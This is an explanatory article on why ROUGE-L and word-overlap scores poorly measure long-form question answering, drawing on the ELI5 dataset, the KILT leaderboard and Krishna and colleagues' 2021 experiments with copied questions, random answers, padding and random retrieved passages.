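# Why ROUGE and lexical overlap fail for long-form question answering

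## Long-form answers, the ELI5 dataset and how ROUGE is computed

Long-form question answering (LFQA) is the task of answering an open question with a paragraph or more of explanation. In a typical system, a retriever searches a large collection of text for documents relevant to the question, and a language model reads those documents and writes the answer. To compare systems, researchers need a way to grade their answers. For years, they usually had a system answer a question that a person had already answered, then counted the words that the two answers shared. The questions mostly came from ELI5, a dataset of about 270,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The score was mostly ROUGE-L, which Chin-Yew Lin devised in 2004 for grading summaries.

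Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, reported that ROUGE-L is a poor measure of answer quality and easy to game, even though their own system ranked first on the public ELI5 leaderboard at the time. Some of the reasons lie in how the dataset was created and how the score is computed.

### Long and short answers

*ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) opens with the question "How do Jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems?" The human answer in the dataset is 327 words long. Its writer first corrects the question (jellyfish do have a rough nervous system), then discusses innate behaviour, short life spans and bodies that are over 95% water. Another writer might have written only about the ring of nerve cells around the animal's bell, or about what other animals need a brain for, and been just as correct.

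By contrast, a program can grade an answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" by comparing it with the string "Canberra". The standard score for such questions is exact match, which lowercases both strings, strips articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and gives 1 if the results are identical and 0 if they are not. If an answer has several names, the dataset can list them all. One common version of TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, has almost 29 accepted strings per question. Exact match sometimes fails, for instance by rejecting a correct name that nobody listed, but an answer that matches is nearly always correct.

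This approach does not work for the jellyfish question, because two people will not write the same 327 words and nobody can list every acceptable paragraph. A grader that compares texts therefore has to give partial credit, which is ambiguous. An answer that shares half its words with the human one might be half right, entirely right but worded differently, or wrong despite the overlap.

### How Fan and colleagues built ELI5

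Fan and colleagues chose the Reddit forum because its users try to write self-contained answers in simple language. They collected threads up to July 2018 and kept those in which both the question and at least one answer had at least two more up-votes than down-votes. This left 272,000 questions. For each one, the answer with the most votes became the reference answer, the human-written text against which a system's answer is scored. In 63% of the threads, at least one other answer also passed the vote filter, but Fan and colleagues used only the top one in their own experiments.

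The vote filter is a fairly weak guarantee. "ELI5: Long Form Question Answering" describes it as ensuring that at least one person besides the author read the thread and found it appropriate. The paper also reports a manual check of 500 random question-answer pairs, in which 94.5% of the reference answers were judged to fully address the question, so the references seem decent on the whole.

Answers in ELI5 are much longer than those in earlier datasets. They average 130.6 words in 6.6 sentences, compared with 2.0 words in TriviaQA, 3.2 in SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and 13.8 in MS MARCO (questions typed into the Bing search engine). The questions are also long, averaging 42 words, because people on the forum often add a paragraph on what they already know or which part puzzles them. "Why" and "how" are by far the most common question words.

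The forum answers had no sources, so Fan and colleagues added some afterwards. They searched the July 2018 archive of Common Crawl, a public copy of a large part of the web, and kept the 100 most relevant pages for each question, excluding Reddit itself. This gave about 200,000 words per question, far more than the models of the time could process. They then selected the 15 passages closest to the question using TF-IDF, a similarity measure that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. These passages, each with a sentence of context on either side, formed a "support document" of about 858 words. In the hand-checked sample, 65% of the support documents contained the full answer and 92% contained something relevant.

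The person who wrote the reference answer was not working from the documents the system reads. A system could therefore summarise its support document faithfully and still share few words with an answer a Redditor wrote from memory.

Fan and colleagues then split the data into 237,000 questions for training, 10,000 for validation and 25,000 for testing, using TF-IDF again to keep near-copies of training questions out of the held-out sets. The dataset is no longer available in its original form, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ELI5* marks it as defunct because Reddit changed the terms of access to its data.

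### What ROUGE counts

ROUGE is a family of scores, and LFQA papers report up to three of them.

ROUGE-1 counts single words that occur in both the system's answer and the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) defined both as recall, the number of matches divided by the number of words (or pairs) in the reference. Fan and colleagues instead report an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the number of matches divided by the number of words (or pairs) in the system's answer.

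ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. Other words may stand in between. Write L for the length of that subsequence, n for the number of words in the system's answer and m for the number in the reference. Then:

- precision: P = L/n
- recall: R = L/m
- ROUGE-L: F = 2PR/(P + R) = 2L/(m + n)

F is twice the number of matched words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. It is 1 when the texts are identical and 0 when they have no word in common.

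To find L, a program fills in a grid with one row per reference word and one column per answer word. Each cell holds the length of the longest common subsequence up to that point in the two texts. If the row's word and the column's word are the same, the cell's value is one more than the value diagonally up and to the left. If they differ, the cell takes the larger of the values above it and to its left. The bottom right cell holds L. The program compares words only as strings and ignores their meaning.

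Lin's general formula has a weight, β, that sets how much recall counts relative to precision. The version above uses β = 1. In the summarisation contests for which he built the score, β was so large that only recall mattered. That is tolerable when every summary has a set length, but it would work badly for free-length answers, because adding words never makes L smaller and a system could raise its recall by writing more. The balanced F gives some protection, because every extra word also increases n.

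Lin illustrates the role of word order with the reference "police killed the gunman". On ROUGE-L, the candidate "police kill the gunman" has L = 3 and scores 0.75, while "the gunman kill police" has L = 2 and scores 0.5. ROUGE-2 scores the two candidates equally because each shares one word pair with the reference, "the gunman". Lin rightly counts this as an advantage of ROUGE-L over ROUGE-2, but ROUGE-L still gives 0.5 to a sentence that reverses who killed whom.

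For texts of several sentences, Lin compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and pools the words that match in any of them. If one candidate sentence matches words 1 and 2 of a five-word reference sentence, and another matches words 1, 3 and 5, the pooled match is four words out of five. This makes the score less sensitive to sentence order, but it is still a count of identical words.

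### A worked example

"Why are almost all boats white?" is another ELI5 question. Suppose the reference answer is "White paint reflects sunlight and keeps the boat cool." The table gives the F scores for two systems' answers.

| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paint absorbs sunlight and keeps the boat warm | No | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Pale colours absorb less heat so decks stay comfortable | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

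All three sentences have nine words. The false answer shares seven of them with the reference, in the same order: white, paint, sunlight, and, keeps, the, boat. So L = 7 and F = 14/18 = 0.78. The two words that differ, "absorbs" for "reflects" and "warm" for "cool", make the answer false, but changing "and" and "the" instead would have lowered the score by the same amount. The sound answer gives the same explanation as the reference but shares no words with it, so L = 0 and F = 0.

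The options in Lin's software do not fix this problem. One option reduces words to their stems, so that "absorbs" matches "absorb", but the sound answer shares no stems with the reference. Another removes very common words, but without "and" and "the", the false answer still scores 0.71 and the sound one still scores 0.

Nine-word sentences exaggerate the effect. Any two 130-word answers about boats will share "the", "of", "is", "boat" and "white", so a real answer rarely scores 0, and it rarely reaches 0.78 either. Scores cluster instead, and every model that Fan and colleagues trained scored between 17 and 24 out of 100. Within such a narrow range, small differences in style or length may affect the score as much as a difference in what the answer claims.

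### Why anyone used it

Lin designed ROUGE to evaluate summaries rather than long-form answers. The Document Understanding Conference (DUC) was a yearly contest for summarisation systems, and Lin cites an estimate that even a simple manual evaluation on its scale would take over 3,000 hours of human work. A program that could replace the human judges would be very useful, provided it ranked the systems as they did.

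Lin tested this by correlating each system's average ROUGE score with its average score from human judges. With ROUGE-L and one reference, the correlation for 100-word summaries of single news documents was 0.83 on the 2001 data and 0.99 on the 2002 data. For 100-word summaries of several documents it fell to between 0.49 and 0.62, and Lin says ROUGE-L did not work well there. It rose above 0.8 again for multi-document summaries of 200 and 400 words. Some of this variation may be noise, as the multi-document tests had only about 30 to 60 summaries per system.

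These correlations are respectable, and they explain much of ROUGE's later popularity. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, refers to thousands of language and vision models evaluated with ROUGE over twenty years. Lin's human judges went through one human summary unit by unit and marked how much of its content the system's summary covered. They were therefore also measuring overlap with a reference, but of content rather than words. The correlations show that shared words can stand in for shared content when everyone is summarising the same article. They have no bearing on whether a text is true, or whether it is good in a way that the reference is not.

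A summary is also much more constrained than an answer. The article fixes the facts and supplies most of the vocabulary, so two competent summaries tend to resemble each other. Krishna and colleagues make this contrast when they attribute ROUGE-L's failure to the large and relatively unconstrained space of possible answers in LFQA.

Fan and colleagues describe their task as related to multi-document summarisation, which makes ROUGE a natural choice, but they acknowledge "the diversity of possible answers to a question" as a difference between the two tasks. They used ROUGE for one aspect of quality, accuracy, and had people judge fluency, correctness and overall preference. They relied on average scores over the whole test set and made no claim about single answers. They found these averages "useful to rank different related models", meaning models of the same general design.

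They also say that ROUGE cannot be used to compare an abstractive system, which writes its own sentences, with an extractive one, which copies sentences from the documents. Their own results support this. Checking a small sample against the support documents, they found 40% of the extractive model's answers accurate and only 19% of the best abstractive model's answers fully accurate, yet the extractive model had the lower ROUGE-L score (17.5 against 23.1). The ROUGE-L ranking did match two other judgments, since the abstractive answers were more often relevant to the question (84% against 68%) and crowdworkers preferred them by a small margin. But it did not match accuracy, which was the aspect they had chosen ROUGE-L to measure.

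As a partial remedy, Fan and colleagues proposed ROUGE-20%. The model receives the question, the support document and the first 80% of the reference answer, and has to write the rest. ROUGE then compares its ending with the real one. Because the opening shows which explanation the writer chose, fewer endings are valid and word overlap is more informative. Fan and colleagues report that this score correlates with human judgments of quality, and they asked later researchers to publish it alongside the full score. It only works for models that generate text in sequence, and it requires showing the model most of the reference answer, which is awkward for any benchmark that keeps its test answers secret. The benchmark that became the standard for comparing ELI5 systems adopted plain ROUGE-L.

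### How KILT scores an answer

*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) combines eleven datasets that require outside knowledge, including ELI5, and links them all to one copy of Wikipedia from August 2019. Researchers submit their systems' outputs for hidden test sets, and the results appear on a public leaderboard. Using Wikipedia was a real change for ELI5, because Fan and colleagues had initially tried it and found that it did not cover the range of questions people ask on the forum.

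KILT keeps more than one reference answer per question and scores a system's answer by its highest ROUGE-L against any of them. Petroni and colleagues report an average of 4.69 reference answers per ELI5 question, while Krishna and colleagues report 12. The smaller average may also cover the training questions.

Adding references can raise the score of a good answer that happens to resemble one of them, but it can't lower the score of a bad answer, because the score is the maximum over all references. In the boat example, suppose a second Redditor had written "Pale colours absorb less heat so the cabin stays bearable." The sound answer now shares six words with a reference, and its score rises from 0 to 12/19, or 0.63. The false answer keeps its 0.78 because its best match is still the first reference.

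The leaderboard scores retrieval separately, using R-precision. If a full set of evidence for an answer contains R Wikipedia pages, R-precision is the fraction of the system's top R results that are among those pages. For ELI5 a single page is enough, so R is 1 and R-precision measures whether annotators marked the system's top-ranked page as evidence.

Those marks are not very reliable. Petroni and colleagues ran four retrieval systems on each question and asked crowdworkers whether each resulting passage contained enough evidence to answer it. They considered only passages that shared at least 10% of their tokens with a reference answer, so the retrieval score also depends partly on word overlap. A passage counted if two of its three annotators accepted it. This left a usable page for 1,507 of the 3,000 validation questions and 600 of the 2,000 test questions. Agreement between annotators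 was 0.1 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect. Petroni and colleagues point out that ELI5 answers cannot always be traced to Wikipedia, and that unmarked pages may contain the same evidence.

KILT ROUGE-L, the headline score, combines the two grades. An answer keeps its ROUGE-L score if the system's top page is an annotated one, and gets 0 otherwise. Petroni and colleagues wanted systems to back up their output with evidence, and the rule is easy to defend for questions with one-word answers. In the boat example, however, the false answer would keep its 0.78 as long as the system ranked the right page first. A word-for-word copy of the reference would get 0 if the system ranked a different page first, even one that explained the matter perfectly well. Most answers get 0 because so few pages are annotated. One of the first systems on the benchmark, which paired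 the dense retriever DPR with the language model BART, scored 17.4 on plain ROUGE-L and 1.9 on KILT ROUGE-L, because its top page was not the annotated one for roughly nine questions in ten.

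## Why copied questions and random answers score well

In 2021, Krishna and colleagues raised the best KILT ROUGE-L score on ELI5 from 1.9 to 2.4. Their system's retriever turns the question and every paragraph-length chunk of Wikipedia into vectors, and fetches the seven chunks whose vectors best match the question's. They trained the retriever on ELI5 to move each question's vector closer to that of its own answer and further from those of some 12,000 other answers. The generator is a Routing Transformer, a language model in which each word attends only to its neighbours and to a cluster of related words, which reduces the computation needed for long inputs. They trained the generator first on about 28,000 books published before 1919, and then on ELI5 questions with the retrieved chunks placed in front.

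The retriever had little to do with the system's rank. It ranked an annotated page first for 10.7% of the test questions, exactly as often as the DPR retriever in the earlier record holder, BART + DPR. The lead came from plain ROUGE-L, where the new system scored 23.2 and BART + DPR scored 17.4. To test whether such a lead meant better answers, Krishna and colleagues computed ROUGE-L for some answers that were certain to be useless and some that people had written.

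### Useless answers and human answers

Krishna and colleagues submitted two kinds of useless answers to the public leaderboard. One was the question copied five times. The other was an answer drawn at random from the training set, which reads like an ELI5 answer but is about something else.

The table gives two human scores, both computed from the reference answers. The first compares the longest reference answer for each question with the others. The second, listed as the best reference answer, is the score of the two references for each question that are most alike. The table also includes RAG, a system that trains a retriever together with BART. KILT keeps its test answers hidden, so the human answers have only validation scores.

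| Answer | ROUGE-L, validation | ROUGE-L, test |
|---|---|---|
| Random training answer | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Question copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| The 2021 system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest reference answer | 21.2 | – |
| Best reference answer | 26.2 | – |

On the validation questions, the copied question outscored both earlier retrieval systems, RAG and BART + DPR, and came within about a point of the longest human answer. On the test questions it still beat RAG but scored half a point below BART + DPR. The random answer beat RAG on both sets, though by only 0.1 on validation, and never beat BART + DPR. Roy (2021) therefore slightly overstates the result in *Progress and Challenges in Long-Form Open-Domain Question Answering*, a post on Google's research blog, by saying that trivial baselines beat both systems. Only the copied question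 beat both, and only on validation. The metric still does poorly on the test questions, where it scores BART + DPR's answers only half a point above a copy of the question.

Krishna and colleagues give the example of a question about shielding electronics. A human answer recommending a sealed metal container scored 18.6. The system's answer, which warns that shielding is slow and expensive, scored 19.0. A random answer from the training set, about why "fast lane" is a misleading term, scored 19.4.

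### What people preferred

The system outscored the longest reference answers on ROUGE-L, 24.4 to 21.2, but human readers preferred the references. Krishna and colleagues asked 20 volunteers, most of them graduate students in computer science, to compare the two. Each volunteer saw a question with the system's answer and the longest reference answer in random order, and chose the one that answered the question better. Over 203 comparisons, they chose the reference 68% of the time and the system 14% of the time, and called the rest ties.

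Krishna and colleagues also asked the volunteers which answer was more coherent and which was more factually correct, but fewer responded because people with little time could skip these questions. Those who answered preferred the reference by 71% to 7% on coherence and by 76% to 2% on correctness. Some volunteers said afterwards that both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but that one eventually went off topic.

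These numbers call for some caution because the volunteers often didn't know the subject and found paragraph-length answers hard to compare. Picking the longest reference may also have helped the human side, since a longer answer can cover more. But the margin is large, and Fan and colleagues had found a similar one without selecting for length. Crowdworkers in their study preferred the top-voted Reddit answer to each model's answer at least 85.5% of the time.

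ROUGE-L was also a poor guide to smaller choices because it could hide trade-offs. The generator has a setting, p, that controls how often it picks less likely words. The system scored 23.2 on the test set with p at 0.6 and 21.5 with p at 0.9. When Krishna and colleagues had volunteers compare the two versions, they favored the 0.6 version by 41% to 30% on how well it answered the question, but the 0.9 version by 50% to 27% on coherence.

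### Is the human score a fair ceiling?

The scores for human answers are meant as a ceiling for system scores, but they may be too low. Someone who answers a question on Reddit can read the answers already posted, and Krishna and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that later writers may want to offer a perspective that doesn't overlap with the earlier ones. If so, the references for one question resemble each other less than answers written independently would.

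Some evidence supports this. Krishna and colleagues copied answers from similar questions in the training set and used the references to pick the best copy, which scored 28.5. The best reference scored 26.2. The copy may have scored higher because the copied answers come from other threads, whose writers were not trying to differ from these references. But the comparison isn't clean, because the number of answers to choose from also differs.

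Human answers can resemble each other far more when the questions and instructions are narrower. Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022), in *ASQA*, collected answers to 6,316 ambiguous factual questions, such as who ruled France in 1830, a year with two rulers. Their annotators went through training and worked from the same list of short answers, which they had to join into a paragraph. The average ROUGE-L between two such paragraphs was 49.6. The same calculation on ELI5 gave 16.9. (This is lower than the 21.2 and 26.2 in the table because it averages over all pairs of references, while the table's scores use the best match.)

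Stelmakh and colleagues conclude that right answers are better defined in ASQA, but they warn that the shared list may inflate the agreement. Their score of 49.6 therefore doesn't estimate what two independent ELI5 writers would score. It does suggest that the ceiling on ELI5 is low largely because the questions are open-ended and the writers are free to answer them in different ways, and that not every long-form dataset would have such a low ceiling.

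If the true ceiling on ELI5 were 30 or more, good systems would have more room to stand out. The scores at the bottom would stay the same, with 20.0 for the copied question and 16.1 for RAG, and people would still have preferred the reference answers to a system with a higher score.

### Where the points come from

Long English texts always share words like "the", "of" and "is", and ROUGE-L counts these the same as any other words. For example, a passable reference for the question about white boats is "It is because the heat of the sun is strong", and an answer to a question about flying is "It is because the air in the cabin is dry". Each has ten words, and six of them match in order (it, is, because, the, the, is), so the score is 0.6 even though the sentences share no nouns or adjectives.

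The effect is weaker in longer texts but doesn't disappear. If a random answer and a reference both have 130 words, a score of 0.16 requires about 21 matching words in the same order. That is not many, since the matching words don't have to be adjacent and common words come up every few words.

Krishna and colleagues measured how much overlap is of this kind. About 40% of the words in human ELI5 answers also occur in randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraphs. The figure drops to 15% when they count only nouns, names and numbers that don't appear in the question.

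A random training answer also has the advantage of being written by a Redditor. People on the forum open their explanations in similar ways, address the reader as "you" and hedge with the same phrases. The 2021 system learned these habits. Its answer on white boats uses the phrase "those are the ones I know of" twice and includes an "Edit" of the kind Reddit users add after posting. Such phrases carry almost no information, but many references contain the same words.

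Unlike a random answer, a copied question scores well because it contains the topic words, even though it has little of the forum's usual phrasing. Human answers repeat some of these words too, so an answer about white boats will probably say "boats" and "white" several times. Krishna and colleagues found that about 8% of the nouns, names and numbers in a human answer come from the question, compared with 13% in their system's answers.

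Copying the question several times also weakens the requirement that matching words appear in the same order. If a reference contains "white", "boats" and "are" in that order, one copy of "Why are almost all boats white?" can match only one of them, because the question has them in reverse. Three copies can match all three, with "white" in the first, "boats" in the second and "are" in the third. As more copies are added, ROUGE-L comes close to a plain count of shared words and loses most of the protection that Lin built in with word order.

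### When extra words raise the score

Krishna and colleagues used five copies of the question because longer outputs tend to score higher on ELI5, even though the balanced F score is meant to penalize extra words. The formula shows how small that penalty is.

Take an answer that scores F = 2L/(m + n), with m words in the reference and n in the answer. Now add k words, and suppose that they lengthen the common subsequence by j. The new score is

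F′ = 2(L + j)/(m + n + k).

It is higher than F when

(L + j)(m + n) > L(m + n + k).

Subtracting L(m + n) from both sides leaves j(m + n) > Lk. Dividing by k(m + n) gives

j/k > L/(m + n) = F/2.

So padding raises the score whenever the share of added words that match is greater than half the current score. The 2021 system scored roughly F = 0.24, which puts the threshold at 0.12, or about one word in eight. At F = 0.16, the threshold is one word in twelve or thirteen.

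These thresholds are low. If a random answer is as long as the reference, its score equals the share of its words that match, so about 16% of the words in unrelated Reddit prose match. That is above the 12% needed to improve an answer that scores 0.24. Added words would match somewhat less often than 16%, because the existing answer has already matched some of the reference's words. Still, even irrelevant padding can raise the score, and relevant padding usually will.

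To measure the effect of length, Krishna and colleagues scored only the first part of each of their system's answers. They then repeated that part until it was as long as the original answer and scored it again.

| Share of answer kept | Average words kept | ROUGE-L when cut | ROUGE-L when cut and repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| 20% | 37 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| 30% | 56 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
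| 50% | 93 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| 80% | 149 | 24.2 | 24.3 |
| 100% | 187 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

The score rises throughout the answer, but the second half adds only one point. With a reference of 103 words, the average length that Stelmakh and colleagues give for ELI5, L would have to grow from about 23 to about 35 over those last 94 words. That is one match every seven or eight words, barely above the threshold. The system's later sentences therefore raised ROUGE-L little more than filler would have, which fits the volunteers' complaint that one of the answers drifted off topic.

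The same calculation gives an implausible result for the shortest cut. An 18-word text needs more than ten matching words to score 17.4 against a 103-word reference, but only three or four against a 20-word reference. Since KILT counts only the highest-scoring reference, a short answer probably gets its score from a short reference. The formula holds for each reference, but the reference that counts can change as the answer gets longer.

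Repeating a shortened text recovers little of the score lost by cutting it. Ten copies of the first tenth score 18.2, only 0.8 above a single copy and far below the full text's 24.4. Repetition mostly helps with word order, since it adds no new words to match. But it didn't lower the score either, even though it made every answer ten times as long without adding information. Krishna and colleagues report no score for a single copy of the question, so it is unclear how much the four extra copies contributed to the 20.0 that five copies scored.

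Length may also account for some of the system's lead over its rivals, as Krishna and colleagues suggest. They couldn't see the rivals' leaderboard answers, but a public demo of a BART model wrote 59 words on average, against 187 for their own system. With its answers cut to 56 words, their system still scored 22.2, 3.7 points above BART + DPR. If BART + DPR wrote answers as short as the demo's, length would explain a little over two points of a six-point lead. Something else, such as the system's better imitation of Reddit prose, would have to explain the rest.

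Fan and colleagues had earlier adjusted answer length too. They chose the number of sentences for their extractive models to maximise ROUGE on the validation set. They also tuned length limits for their abstractive models and settled on a minimum of 200 words, although the average reference had 131.

### When extra words lower the score

More recent work seems to contradict this. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected answers from seven language models on ASQA and two other datasets, and sorted them into five groups by length. ROUGE-L fell as the answers got longer. They attribute this to precision, since adding material that is not in the reference reduces the share of the answer that matches it.

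Both results fit the same formula. Added words raise the score F only if the fraction of them that match is above F/2, so the threshold rises with the score. Suppose a 65-word answer has 20 matches with a reference, and its writer adds 60 words that contain 8 more, or one match per 7.5 words. The score rises from 0.21 to 0.22 against a 130-word reference, but falls from 0.31 to 0.29 against a 65-word reference, which is about the average length in ASQA.

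A short reference also limits how well a long answer can score, because L can't be larger than m. An answer of 187 words can't score above 0.52 against a 65-word reference, even if it contains the whole reference word for word. ASQA has only two references per question, while ELI5 has about 12, so a long answer is less likely to have a long reference to match in ASQA.

The two studies also differ in method. Krishna and colleagues shortened the same set of answers, so only the length changed. Xian and colleagues compared answers by different models to different questions, so the long ones may have scored lower for reasons other than length. Their explanation is plausible, but grouping answers by length isn't enough to establish it.

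Scores also fall on ELI5 once the text is long enough. Fan and colleagues scored the entire support document, about 858 words, as an answer, and it got 10.2. For a reference of average length, this score implies about 50 matching words, more than the 2021 system's answers would have on the same assumption, but the other 800 words greatly reduce precision. ROUGE-L therefore peaks at a certain answer length, which depends on the length and number of the references. On ELI5, the 2021 models wrote answers shorter than this length, and the models that Xian and colleagues tested appear to have exceeded it on their datasets.

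An answer can lose points in this way because it is more complete than the reference. *PreWoMe* (2023), which presents a method that uses a question's presuppositions to help answer it, gives an example from ASQA. Asked about a song called "Stuck in the Middle", the method included two songs of that name, by Tai Verdes and by Boys Like Girls, that the dataset's annotators had left out. Omitting them would have raised the answer's F score. The paper therefore reports ROUGE-L recall, which does not penalize longer answers.

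Using recall avoids penalizing correct additions, but it also avoids penalizing every other kind. The share of added words that must match before padding raises the score falls from F/2 to zero, so a single extra match raises the score no matter how many useless words come with it. *PreWoMe* presents the change as a way to stop deductions without giving credit for the extra content. However, the sentences about the two songs can still raise the score by accident if they contain a "the" or an "is" that extends the common subsequence.

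### Choosing sentences with sight of the reference

Human answers to the same ELI5 question rarely get a ROUGE score above 30, but a text can score higher. Fan and colleagues built an oracle, a procedure that can see the reference, to estimate how well a system could do by copying sentences from its sources.

Trying every combination of sentences would take too long, so the oracle builds its answer step by step. It adds the sentences whose words are most similar to the reference by TF-IDF, keeps the ten most promising selections at each step, and uses at most ten sentences. It then picks the selection with the highest ROUGE. Using all 100 web pages collected for each question, the oracle reached a ROUGE-L of 40.3, compared with 23.1 for the paper's best abstractive model. Both scores use a single reference, so they are not directly comparable with KILT's.

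The result shows that the words of a typical reference appear on the web in sentences a system could copy. It is weaker evidence that those sentences would answer the question. The oracle searches about 200,000 words for the sentences most similar to one particular answer, and in that much text it would find a fair amount of similarity by chance. No system could choose the same sentences without seeing the reference. Fan and colleagues had people rate their models' output, but they report no such ratings for the oracle.

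The oracle's other scores also suggest loose resemblance. It reached 54.8 on ROUGE-1 but only 8.6 on ROUGE-2, so it matched many single words and few adjacent pairs. The best abstractive model scored 28.9 and 5.4, which is higher on ROUGE-2 relative to ROUGE-1.

Fan and colleagues conclude from the oracle's results that an ideal model would have to read tens of thousands of words. When they limited the oracle to the support document, its score fell to 19.9, and they infer that the document leaves out much of the relevant information. To see where the missing sentences were, they took 1,000 questions, ranked 500 passages for each by similarity to the question, and ran the oracle again. Fewer than 9% of the oracle's sentences came from the top 20 passages, and most of its answers used at least one sentence from the bottom 100.

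It seems at least as likely that much of the overlap is accidental. If the oracle had picked passages without regard to rank, 4% of its sentences would have come from the top 20. The actual figure is at most about twice that, so the sentences that best match a reference are scattered widely, with only a slight preference for passages that resemble the question. Accidental overlap would produce this pattern, but TF-IDF could also be bad at ranking passages, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Still, most of the support documents in the hand-checked sample contained the full answer, so it's hard to blame the low score of 19.9 mainly on missing information.

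The oracle limited to the support document is a better test of copying than the one that could choose from the whole web. Even with access to the reference answer, it scored 3.2 points lower than the best abstractive model, which made frequent errors. Fan and colleagues suggest that abstractive models score higher because they can adapt to the way Redditors write. A sentence copied from a website keeps the website's wording, which can lower its ROUGE-L score more than an error would.

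## Why the score does not show whether retrieval was used

ROUGE-L compares the answer only with the reference, so a high score doesn't show that a system used the documents it retrieved. Copying a sentence from a relevant web page can even lower the score. In the boat example, a system that copied the sound answer from a retrieved page would score 0, while one that ignored the page and reproduced the reference from memory would score 1.

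The score would not show whether a system used its retrieved documents even if every system did. To test whether their own system used its documents, Krishna and colleagues gave it the wrong ones.

### The random-document control

The researchers trained the system as usual, but when it answered the validation questions, they replaced the retrieved passages with random ones from Wikipedia. The model, the questions and the sampling settings stayed the same. A system that depended on its passages should have written much worse answers.

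Krishna and colleagues compared the two sets of answers on ROUGE-L and counted how many of their words occur in the passages the retriever found. The answers written from random passages are the baseline for this count. The model wrote them without seeing the retrieved passages, so any shared words come from ordinary English or the topic. The last column gives the same counts for the top-ranked human answers.

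| | Given retrieved passages | Given random passages | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 24.42 | 24.20 | – |
| Words found in the retrieved passages | 52.3% | 51.2% | 54.1% |
| Word pairs found in the retrieved passages | 9.0% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Nouns, names and numbers found in the retrieved passages but not in the question | 34.4% | 31.7% | 28.8% |
| Nouns, names and numbers found in random passages but not in the question | 11.9% | 12.1% | 15.1% |

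ROUGE-L fell by only 0.22 and word overlap by 1.1 points. Much of the overlap of about 52% consists of common words, since both sets of answers share 38% to 39% of their words with random passages.

Counting only nouns, names and numbers removes most of that noise. An answer written without seeing the retrieved passages still shares 31.7% of these words with them, compared with about 12% with random passages. That gap of roughly 20 points comes from writing about the same topic. Showing the model the retrieved passages adds just 2.7 points, so they had only a very small effect.

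Krishna and colleagues also checked whether answers that shared more words with the retrieved passages scored higher on ROUGE-L. The rank correlation was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. They count this as further evidence that the answers were not grounded in the documents. But the low correlation suggests at least as strongly that ROUGE-L would hardly have distinguished a more grounded answer from a less grounded one.

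Poor retrieval does not seem to fully explain why ROUGE-L barely changed when random passages replaced the retrieved ones. The retriever found at least one annotated document for only about 23% of the questions, and a sensible model should ignore useless passages. But the scores were also close on that 23%, where ROUGE-L was 23.74 with the retrieved passages and 23.91 with random ones. Word overlap with the retrieved passages was 54.4% and 52.5%, respectively, and its correlation with ROUGE-L was 0.13. Some of these passages may still have lacked the answer, since KILT scores retrieval by whole pages and the system reads only a chunk. Even so, a model that used good documents when it had them should have shown a clearer difference.

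The model did not need the retrieved passages to answer the question about shielding electronics. Given random passages instead, it recommended a Faraday cage, the kind of sealed metal container that the human answer describes. That answer scored 24.8, while its answer from the retrieved passages scored 19.0.

### What readers could tell apart

Because ROUGE-L is unreliable, Krishna and colleagues also had their volunteers compare the two versions without knowing which was which. With the sampling setting p at 0.6, the volunteers thought the version with retrieved passages answered the question better in 40% of comparisons, and the version with random passages in 33%. With p at 0.9, the figures were 31% for retrieved passages and 37% for random ones. The rest were ties.

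These differences could easily be due to chance. The votes split 78 to 64 in the first comparison and 52 to 63 in the second. If the volunteers had no real preference, splits at least this uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time in the first case and about a third of the time in the second. But samples of this size can also miss a modest benefit. With ties excluded, the first result is compatible with the retrieved passages winning between 47% and 63% of the time.

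Krishna and colleagues note that the finer judgments at p = 0.6 had too few ratings to support conclusions. Only 22 ratings compared the answers' coherence, and 21 compared their factual correctness. On correctness, 10 ratings favored the answers generated with retrieved passages, 2 favored those generated with random passages, and 9 were ties. At p = 0.9, 82 ratings on the same question slightly favored the random passages, 29 to 23. The 10 to 2 split is therefore not good evidence of a hidden benefit from retrieval, although correctness is the judgment most likely to show one.

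### The earlier sign in the ELI5 paper

Fan and colleagues had published a similar result two years earlier. They trained two kinds of model, each with and without the support document. One was a language model that treats the question, document and answer as one continuous text, and the other was a Seq2Seq model that encodes the question and document, then generates the answer.

The table includes two other measures from the same experiments. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts each next word of the reference answer, so lower is better. Noun accuracy is how often a model correctly predicts a noun in the reference answer, given all the words before it.

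| Model | ROUGE-L | Perplexity | Noun accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no document | 23.1 | 42.2 | 31.0% |
| Language model with document | 20.5 | 33.9 | 30.9% |
| Seq2Seq, no document | 22.7 | 52.9 | 21.7% |
| Seq2Seq with document | 22.8 | 55.1 | 27.6% |

Adding the support document lowered the language model's ROUGE-L by 2.6 points and left the Seq2Seq model's practically unchanged. Missing information is unlikely to explain these results, since most of the support documents checked by hand contained the full answer.

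The Seq2Seq model evidently took something from the documents that ROUGE-L didn't detect. In the other columns, its accuracy rose by almost six points on nouns and by three to four points on verbs and adjectives, although its perplexity got slightly worse, so the picture isn't entirely consistent. The language model's better perplexity is harder to interpret because that model learned to predict the words of the document as well as those of the answer, so adding documents also gave it far more text to learn from.

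Fan and colleagues compared separately trained models. The random-document control by Krishna and colleagues isolates the effect of the documents much better because it changed the input to a single trained model.

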